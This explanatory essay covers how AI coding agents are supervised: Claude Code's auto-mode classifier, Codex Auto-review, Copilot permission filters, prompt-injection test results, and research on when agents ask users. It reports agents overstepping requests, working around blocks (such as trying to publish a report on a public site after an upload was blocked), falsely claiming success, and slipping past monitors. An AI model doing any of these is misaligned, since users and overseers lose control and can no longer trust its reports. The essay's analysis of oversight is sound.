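Lists can also be too strict, even when carefully maintained. Staff at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, curated lists of approved commands by hand, but the agent's piped commands were still rejected, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers. A piped command feeds the output of one command into another, so a rule written for either command alone may not match the combination.

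Software can check a command's text more easily than its effects. This is the underlying difficulty with rules and classifiers, and the permitted sets of delegation theory have a similar one.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions that users previously made at permission prompts. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow on those plans. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Some sessions still start in manual mode, including unattended runs and sessions in organizations with special settings for health data. Unattended runs refuse any call that needs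 approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance.

When Claude wants to take an action, Claude Code applies these checks in order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. Deny rules block, ask rules produce a prompt, and narrow allow rules let the action run. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run any program.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder without review. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as Claude's own settings.
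3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try something else.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for leaving these out. Claude's arguments, such as a claim that the user has already agreed, can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions before Claude reads them.

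Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Giving it only the tool calls led it to miss the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up.

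The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. Anthropic published these results for the launch version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases where Claude overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
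| Attempts to send data outside missed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the 17% is based on only 52 real cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Later versions use a newer model and more detailed rules, so they may do better.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. The same mistake could easily happen in the shop, where "remove duplicates" sounds like consent to delete 312 records.

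#### What it blocks, and what happens next

At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, which covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The current list is longer and more specific, and includes updating a live service, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and disabling tests that guard security. Anthropic has relaxed at least one rule. Claude could not push code straight to a project's main branch at launch, but now usually can.

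After a block, Claude should look for a safer way to reach the same goal without trying to bypass the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Users can approve many blocked actions, but they have to be specific. Telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier then blocks matching actions. But a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. A written deny rule avoids this.

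If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. An unattended run may have nobody to prompt. In that case, the launch version ended the run, while the current version refuses the action and lets Claude continue.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside. To do these things, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions. If a command would delete the user's home directory or other essential folders, Claude Code by default prompts a user in a terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Friday, the software assistant that rescheduled meetings, decided for itself when its five minutes ran out.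 Refusing is a much safer default when the action can't be undone.

A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, but a classifier monitoring only the subagent would treat them as the user's own. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, as well as each of its actions and its finished work.

### Harm in real sessions

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. How much this difference means depends on how Anthropic chose and graded the sessions. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the first scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting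 rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

Both percentages are for harm of severity 7 or above. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. If the shop's website were already using the new database, deleting a spouse's record would count as a 7.

Anthropic published no sample sizes, and users chose the mode themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, and auto mode would look safer even if its classifier did nothing.

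The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. The comparison is mildly reassuring, because a classifier much worse than human reviewers would probably have done worse here. But an owner can't conclude from it that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

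### Codex and Copilot

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what Codex can technically do from when it must ask for approval. The technical limits come from a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in its workspace, but it needs approval to use the internet or change files elsewhere. The modes below differ mainly in who gives that approval, and the last two rows show the rival products.

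| Mode | What runs without review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, ask for approval | Work inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | A separate agent, for most requests |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nobody |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Most reading, edits in the project folder, and actions under narrow allow rules | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
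| GitHub Copilot, assisted permissions | Requests that a model classifies as clearly safe | The user |

The ChatGPT desktop app always offers the first mode, but users have to enable Auto-review and full access in the settings before they can select them. OpenAI is therefore more cautious about its default than Anthropic, which now starts most interactive sessions with the automated reviewer.

Auto-review grades each request by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user authorized them. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. Requests to control a desktop app still go to the user, according to OpenAI.

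Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user got three requests instead of 720.

They also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic, judged against what users had approved themselves. They treat this as a measure of usability. People approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, so agreeing with them makes Auto-review convenient but is weak evidence that it judges well. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped.

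GitHub (2026) made assisted permissions generally available in October. Copilot's filter, unlike Claude Code's, sends the user any request that isn't clearly safe. This keeps the person involved but can produce many more prompts. If Anthropic had sent every objection from its cautious first stage to the user, 10,000 harmless actions would have produced 850 prompts. With the second stage, about 40 are blocked, and Claude resolves most of those without asking the user.

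Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against hidden instructions in web pages and files. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are of limited use for comparing the filters, because most of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models. Auto-review made a bigger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access instead of Auto-review. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

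### People disagree about what is risky

A filter needs a definition of a dangerous action, and reasonable people define it differently. The three companies in Vorwerck's article all use auto mode, but they make different exceptions. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and its contents. One of them also reviews every comment on a colleague's code before Claude posts it. The Gusto engineer worries most about live infrastructure. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages, because he doesn't want Claude to contact people on his behalf. The article is promotional and features satisfied customers, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their differences.

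Disagreement also affects the published error rates. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of invented attacks that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because the harm wasn't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Stricter researchers would have counted more of these as failures of the reviewer.

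Some products let owners adjust the rules. Claude Code's users can specify which outside services to trust and what to block, and companies can replace part of Codex's review policy. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination for its always-on agents, where users set custom rules and a separate check reviews actions. This works for preferences people know they have. The shop's owner would probably think to add "ask me before you email customers", but not a rule about shared addresses.

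### Harmless steps that do harm together

Huang and Zhou point out that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the shop's agent saves a backup of the customer records in a temporary folder. Later it runs low on disk space and empties that folder, then removes the old database because it made a backup earlier. Each step looks reasonable to a reviewer who considers it alone, but the shop has lost its only complete copy of the records.

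Small risks also add up. It is sensible for a filter to allow an action with a one in 1,000 chance of losing data, but a job with 200 such actions has about an 18% chance of at least one loss.

One response is to give the reviewer the history of earlier actions. Auto mode's classifier receives Claude's earlier commands, so it could in principle detect that the backup was in the folder Claude emptied. It also treats a chain of joined commands as one action. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but by then it can only attach a warning to the report. A check on the whole session can find steps that are harmful only in combination, but it can prevent the harm only if it runs before the last step.

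Huang and Zhou also recommend limiting the total damage the agent can do, using layers of containment such as a sandbox, restricted network access, limits on how often the agent can call a service, and a budget. Tighter limits make the agent less useful, so the aim is the strictest set that still lets it finish the job. The shop owner could give the agent read-only access to the old database. The three steps above would then be harmless even if nobody recognized the pattern.

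### What the owner no longer sees

When only three actions in 10,000 reach the owner, the owner can give each more attention. This is the main benefit of a filter in Turan's model of a reviewer who tires. But the owner also loses most chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job or that the filter is making mistakes.

The removal of the shop's duplicates could pass every filter described here. The classifier in auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The owner asked the agent to remove duplicates, and the classifier doesn't receive the contents of the customer table, so it can't detect the 47 pairs with different names. If the records are in a file in the project folder, both Claude Code and Codex normally let the agent edit them without review. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying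 questions. The owner still needs a check-in about the stage, because a filter for dangerous commands isn't designed to detect a bad definition of a customer.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in Auto-review. An agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looks innocent, or do something harmful inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They recommend also using other kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of the agent's written reasoning.

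Logs of refusals help owners find false alarms, but they don't include dangerous actions that the filter approved. Gusto found a refusal in about 10% of its session records, which shows that the filter was active but not how much it missed. To find misses, somebody has to review a sample of the approved actions. Manual prompts used to provide some of this review incidentally. Anthropic built its set of 52 real cases partly from actions that employees had refused, and there will be fewer such examples as fewer people see prompts.

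A random audit can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If the owner checks 100 approved actions and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of all approvals could still be bad (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks. A small shop should therefore review every approved deletion and outgoing message, plus a few complete sessions chosen at random. A person or a different model should do the audit, since the model behind the filter would probably repeat its mistakes.

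## When the agent itself decides to ask

An agent that has misunderstood the job can pass every filter, but it can also stop and ask the owner. This takes much less of the owner's attention than reviewing every step, but it works only if the agent notices that a decision is the owner's to make.

### Which decisions belong to the owner

In the shop, the agent could look for four signs:

- Information is missing and the agent can't find it. The owner wants to tell customers about the move but never said when the website will switch over.
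- Several options are acceptable, and the owner probably prefers one. If a customer has two records with different phone numbers, the agent could keep the newer number or both.
- Instructions conflict. The owner wants every customer to keep their store credit, but the new database allows only one balance per email address.
- The agent lacks authority. It finds a saved password that would let it switch the website over, but the owner gave it access only to the databases.

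In the last case, the agent may be completely sure how to finish the job. A confidence threshold like Horvitz's wouldn't make it ask, unless the threshold also accounts for the harm of the agent exceeding its authority.

Choices between acceptable options are harder to sort, because an agent makes hundreds of them and most don't matter. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate each request from 0 to 1. A request scores 0 if it settles every detail, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if the score is above a set threshold. The method also has the agent consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. The shop's owner,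 for example, would accept any name for the new customer table but only some definitions of a customer.

An agent can also be unsure about something the owner can't help with. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. If the agent doesn't know whether its database command will work, it should test the command on a copy of the database, because the owner can only tell it what the command is for.

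### Good and bad questions

A good question can concern any level of the work, from the goal to a single tool call.

| Level | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What are you hoping to achieve? | Can the website close for an hour on Sunday night, or must customers be able to order throughout? |
| Plan | Does this plan look good? | Should I also move the 1,900 customers who haven't ordered for ten years? |
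| Stage | How should I handle duplicates? | In 47 pairs of records, the email address matches but the name doesn't. Are these one customer or two? |
| Action | May I delete 312 records? | May I delete the 265 records that match another on both name and email address? I have tested the backup. |
| Tool call | Which kind of database query should I use? | The mail service rejects my login. Can you give me access, or would you rather send the announcement yourself? |

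Most of the better questions require some work first, such as counting the records or testing the backup. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same when it compared six models' questions about vaguely described software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked about four questions per bug. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, some of which it could have answered from the code, and learned only slightly more. When users told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. Deepseek-v2 asked about technical details that users often wouldn't know.

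In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked a coding agent to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and if so in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID number.

### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most common reasons Claude Code stops, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude itself classified the reasons. The last column adds examples from the shop.

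| Reason for stopping | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Should I match customers by email address alone, or by name as well? |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Can you log in to the new site and tell me what you see? |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Which records do you mean by "old"? |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | I need a login for the mail service. |
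| To get approval before acting | 11% | May I send the announcement? |

Claude offered a choice about three times as often as it sought approval. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

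The figures can't show whether Claude asked the right questions, because they leave out the questions it should have asked and didn't. Suppose Claude asks about one of the two decisions that belong to the user in a simple task, and two of the ten in a complex task. In the complex task, it asks twice as many questions but covers a fifth of the decisions instead of half. The table also counts a choice between two nearly identical programming tools the same as a choice between two definitions of a customer.

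The data are from before auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working, so the mix of reasons may have changed since.

### Tests with something missing

Researchers test whether an agent asks when it should by removing information from its instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 descriptions of real software bugs and had a language model shorten them, leaving out details such as error messages. Another model played the user and could answer the agent's questions from the full description.

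When the researchers required the agents to ask, the agents fixed up to 74% more bugs than they did from the short descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of what it was when given the full descriptions. But without an instruction to ask, the agents almost never asked. In a second test, the researchers mixed full and shortened descriptions and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

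| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked when nothing was missing | Didn't ask when something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% |

For most models, encouragement to ask questions changed how often they asked more than how well they chose when to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly improved on both counts. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would miss a good question that an agent asked after exploring for longer.

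Separating the detection of missing information from coding, and giving it to its own agent, seems to help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of similarly vague tasks in *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. In later tests in *CONTRA*, however, it still often missed necessary questions. *CONTRA* first searches broadly for possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. It had the best balance between missing necessary questions and asking unnecessary ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

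#### Missing targets and missing rules

Fixing a bug rarely harms anyone, so these tests don't show whether agents ask more when a mistake would be serious. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) with 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread.

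Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they hardly changed their behavior when the possible damage was larger. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would affect a shared or live system. By Horvitz's reasoning, the threshold for acting should have been much higher in the second group.

Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three branches to delete, while a danger does not. Very vague requests can also leave the agent without a specific question to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 63% of runs at the second-vaguest level of intent but only 50% at the vaguest.

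The agents often guessed wrong. When the instruction named the target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, they did so in only 9% of such runs, and in 75% they changed something the user hadn't meant them to change.

The software around the model also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but in 11% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps through a dedicated tool. The models tested were mostly small, but newer ones have trouble with unclear instructions too.

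*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four agent programs. The researchers removed the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent mustn't open) from 48 tasks. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions.

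| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal can't get far, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the job, and usually does. The small estimated gain in the last row suggests that agents asked in only about one in twenty of these runs.

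The zero partly reflects the test's design, since nobody had told the agents about the rules they broke, and a careful human might have broken some of them too. But the result is still a good reason for the owner to write down limits, such as not uploading customer data, instead of expecting the agent to ask about them. Huang and colleagues advise users to start by stating what the agent may do and which data it may use.

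A model's performance with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of its performance with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models when instructions were complete, but the two worst, on average, when they were incomplete.

### Training agents to ask

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) explain in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting may not be enough, because prompted models in their experiments either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior during training, with separate rewards for when and how it asks.

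The reward for a question depends on how much the user's reply helps:

reward = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of a language model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the reply. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reply makes no difference, the reward is zero, even if the question was polite and sensible. The other reward depends on whether the request was actually ambiguous, which discourages the model being trained from asking every time.

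This is close to the value of information that Dong and colleagues had agents estimate before asking, except that the trainer measures it after the reply. The trainer must already know the correct answer and whether the request was ambiguous. Both are easy to know for a constructed test question, but nobody has labelled the correct definition of a customer for every small shop. An agent trained this way may therefore learn to ask about the kinds of gaps its trainers thought to include.

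### Predicting when the user would step in

Agents could also learn from the moments when people interrupt them. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. The recordings contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by the users.

Users stepped in to correct mistakes, get past obstacles such as complicated menus, and state preferences. Some hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw which one the agent was choosing, so a question at the start might not have helped.

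Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. The model receives the earlier steps, the current web page and the agent's proposed action, then chooses between asking the user and continuing. Users intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that always continued would be right about 88% of the time. The researchers therefore also score the timing of each prediction:

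score = σ(I − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1)

I is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. For each false alarm before that step, d is how many steps early it was. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result within a fixed range, and dividing by σ(1) makes the best possible score 1.

| Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| The right step, with no false alarms | 1.00 |
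| The right step, after a false alarm one step early | 0.94 |
| No intervention at all | 0.68 |
| One step early only | 0.62 |
| The right step, after a false alarm three steps early | 0.42 |

The score penalizes unnecessary interruptions heavily, which suits users who dislike them. But a model that asks one step too early scores lower than one that never asks. For the shop's owner, a question one step before a bad deletion would be much more useful than no question at all.

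Trained models made predictions that were 61% to 63% more accurate than those of untrained models. When Guo and colleagues built the trained models into live web agents, users rated the agents 36.8% more useful. This is encouraging, but the ratings don't measure whether mistakes were caught. The models learn when people do intervene, which may differ from when they should, as it did for most testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. The training data also left out people who rarely intervened, so the models may work less well for them.

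### The Oversight Game

An agent that learns when to ask may also learn to avoid asking if questions slow it down. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) work out when this would be harmless to the human. In their model, an existing agent proposes an action at each step. A control layer on top of it chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

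| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action runs | The action runs |
| Agent asks | The action runs | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the agent asks, even when the human is watching closely. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. If this makes the agent better off, it doesn't make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that the value each side expects from the rest of the task splits into two parts:

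- agent's value = Φ + A
- human's value = Φ + H

Φ is common to both. A depends only on how the human behaves, and H depends only on how the agent behaves. The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that H doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so the human gets no private benefit from being asked.

When the agent switches to playing, the human's behavior stays the same, so A does too. Any gain for the agent must therefore come from Φ, and the human shares that gain. Since H doesn't fall, the human can't lose overall. For example, if playing raises Φ by 2 and raises H by 1 by sparing the human an interruption, the agent gains 2 and the human gains 3.

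Now suppose the ask-burden assumption fails because the owner would have learned something worth 5 about the shop's customers from the question. The agent still gains 2 by playing, but the owner loses 3.

A weaker guarantee can hold if the two sides' interests stay close, but the theorem gives the human no protection if nothing limits their disagreement. If their total values never differ by more than δ, the human also gains whenever the agent gains more than 2δ. If each side's reward at every step differs from a common reward by at most κ, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step compared with the current one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. For comparison, a simulated agent in Overman and Bayati's first experiment got a penalty of 50 for stepping into lava, so even small disagreements can allow a large loss over a long task.

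Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem is then true by definition, because any gain for one is a gain for the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. But somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe. If nobody lists merging a married couple's records as unsafe, the agent has no reason to ask before doing it.

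One experiment tested this idea on 144 scenarios in which an agent uses tools with incomplete instructions, such as being asked to place a first cryptocurrency trade without being told the amount. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human and oversaw almost every risky situation. The scenarios guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate in this way, but a real person may be tired, away or wrong.

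### Agents that are wrong and don't ask

All of these methods need the agent, or a model predicting for it, to recognize that something needs a human. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent reports its own failures. The agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software and fully solved 290. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The agent could declare failure at any point, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

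The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them, or 80.7%. It solved 80.3% of tasks overall, so a user could learn almost nothing from a claim of success about whether the agent had solved that task.

In many failed runs, the agent had written down its doubts. In one run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", and in another it concluded that it should declare the task infeasible. In both runs it then reported the task as done. Statements that something wasn't working or needed a new approach appeared in 83% of failures, but also in 45% of successes, so an agent that stopped at every such remark would ask many unnecessary questions.

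Kumar and colleagues built a separate monitor that watches for signs of trouble, including these remarks, repeated screens and unusual steps. With false alarms limited to 10%, it detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. When an alarm brought in a stronger model, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. The monitor did poorly on quick, quiet failures and couldn't correct an agent's mistaken beliefs.

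Other agents have similar problems. *CANDID* (2026) found that false claims of success and repetitive loops were the main failures of desktop agents in nearly all the settings it tested. Given more steps, the agents often falsely claimed success in runs that would otherwise have timed out. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that changing the prompt didn't fix failures in which coding agents had misinterpreted the task.

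An agent may also recognize a limit and still not ask. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The agent in Kumar and colleagues' study recognized problems much better when that was its only job. Before each task, the same model checked whether the task was possible, without changing anything. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. Edwards and Schuster also got better results by separating the search for gaps from the work itself.

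The shop's owner could try the same approach by having a second agent read the request and the customer table before any deletion. That agent's only task would be to list what the owner hasn't decided, and it might notice the 47 pairs with different names.

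## Who sets the level, and how it changes with experience

A shop owner might watch an agent closely during its first job and barely look at it during its fiftieth. Others also help decide how closely the agent is supervised. The company that built it chose its default settings, an employer may add rules, and lawmakers have set some minimum requirements. All of them have to judge how much freedom to give an agent with a record of good work.

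### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among newer users. A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.

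Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop reviewing each action and instead let Claude run, stepping in when needed. This is plausible because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely have to interrupt.

But the figures don't show that the new way of supervising works. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain a serious mistake and the user interrupts nine turns. Those interruptions may have stopped nine mistakes, or only about one if they were unrelated to the mistakes. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds or because the agent is slow. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also a fair description, since they let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

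Some of the rise in auto-approval may have little to do with trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some people may have changed the settings simply because they preferred to let the agent work more independently. People who disliked working with agents had probably also quit before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean the agent got better or its users paid less attention.

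Users can step in only if they notice that they need to. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts about agents, then asked 73 experienced users to rate five kinds each. Users generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Such failures include bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. Excessive flattery, by contrast, is easy to spot, and 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

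These ratings are expectations, and nobody tested whether the participants would miss the failures. The counts of past experience also leave out any failures the participants never noticed. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people can let an agent run and rely on catching important failures.

Experience also seemed to make people less worried about failures. Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and their willingness to keep delegating was 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale. Some of this confidence is probably justified, because they had learned how to recover. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and planned to set clearer limits. But a person who has recovered from several mild failures may underestimate a severe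 one of the same kind.

### How developers supervise

The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four kinds of oversight work. They set limits and standing instructions in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, though. Most never looked through its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway didn't work well, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

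This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users supervise by intervening. The researchers suspect that the developers could skip watching because they gave their agents small, quick tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. By early 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work had passed 45 minutes. An agent working that long can do more damage unseen and is much harder to watch steadily.

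When the developers reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an unfamiliar area.

The researchers see these shortcuts as a necessary response to too much material, which seems fair, but agents sometimes depart from their plans and tests sometimes miss flaws. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it means people do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

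The developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

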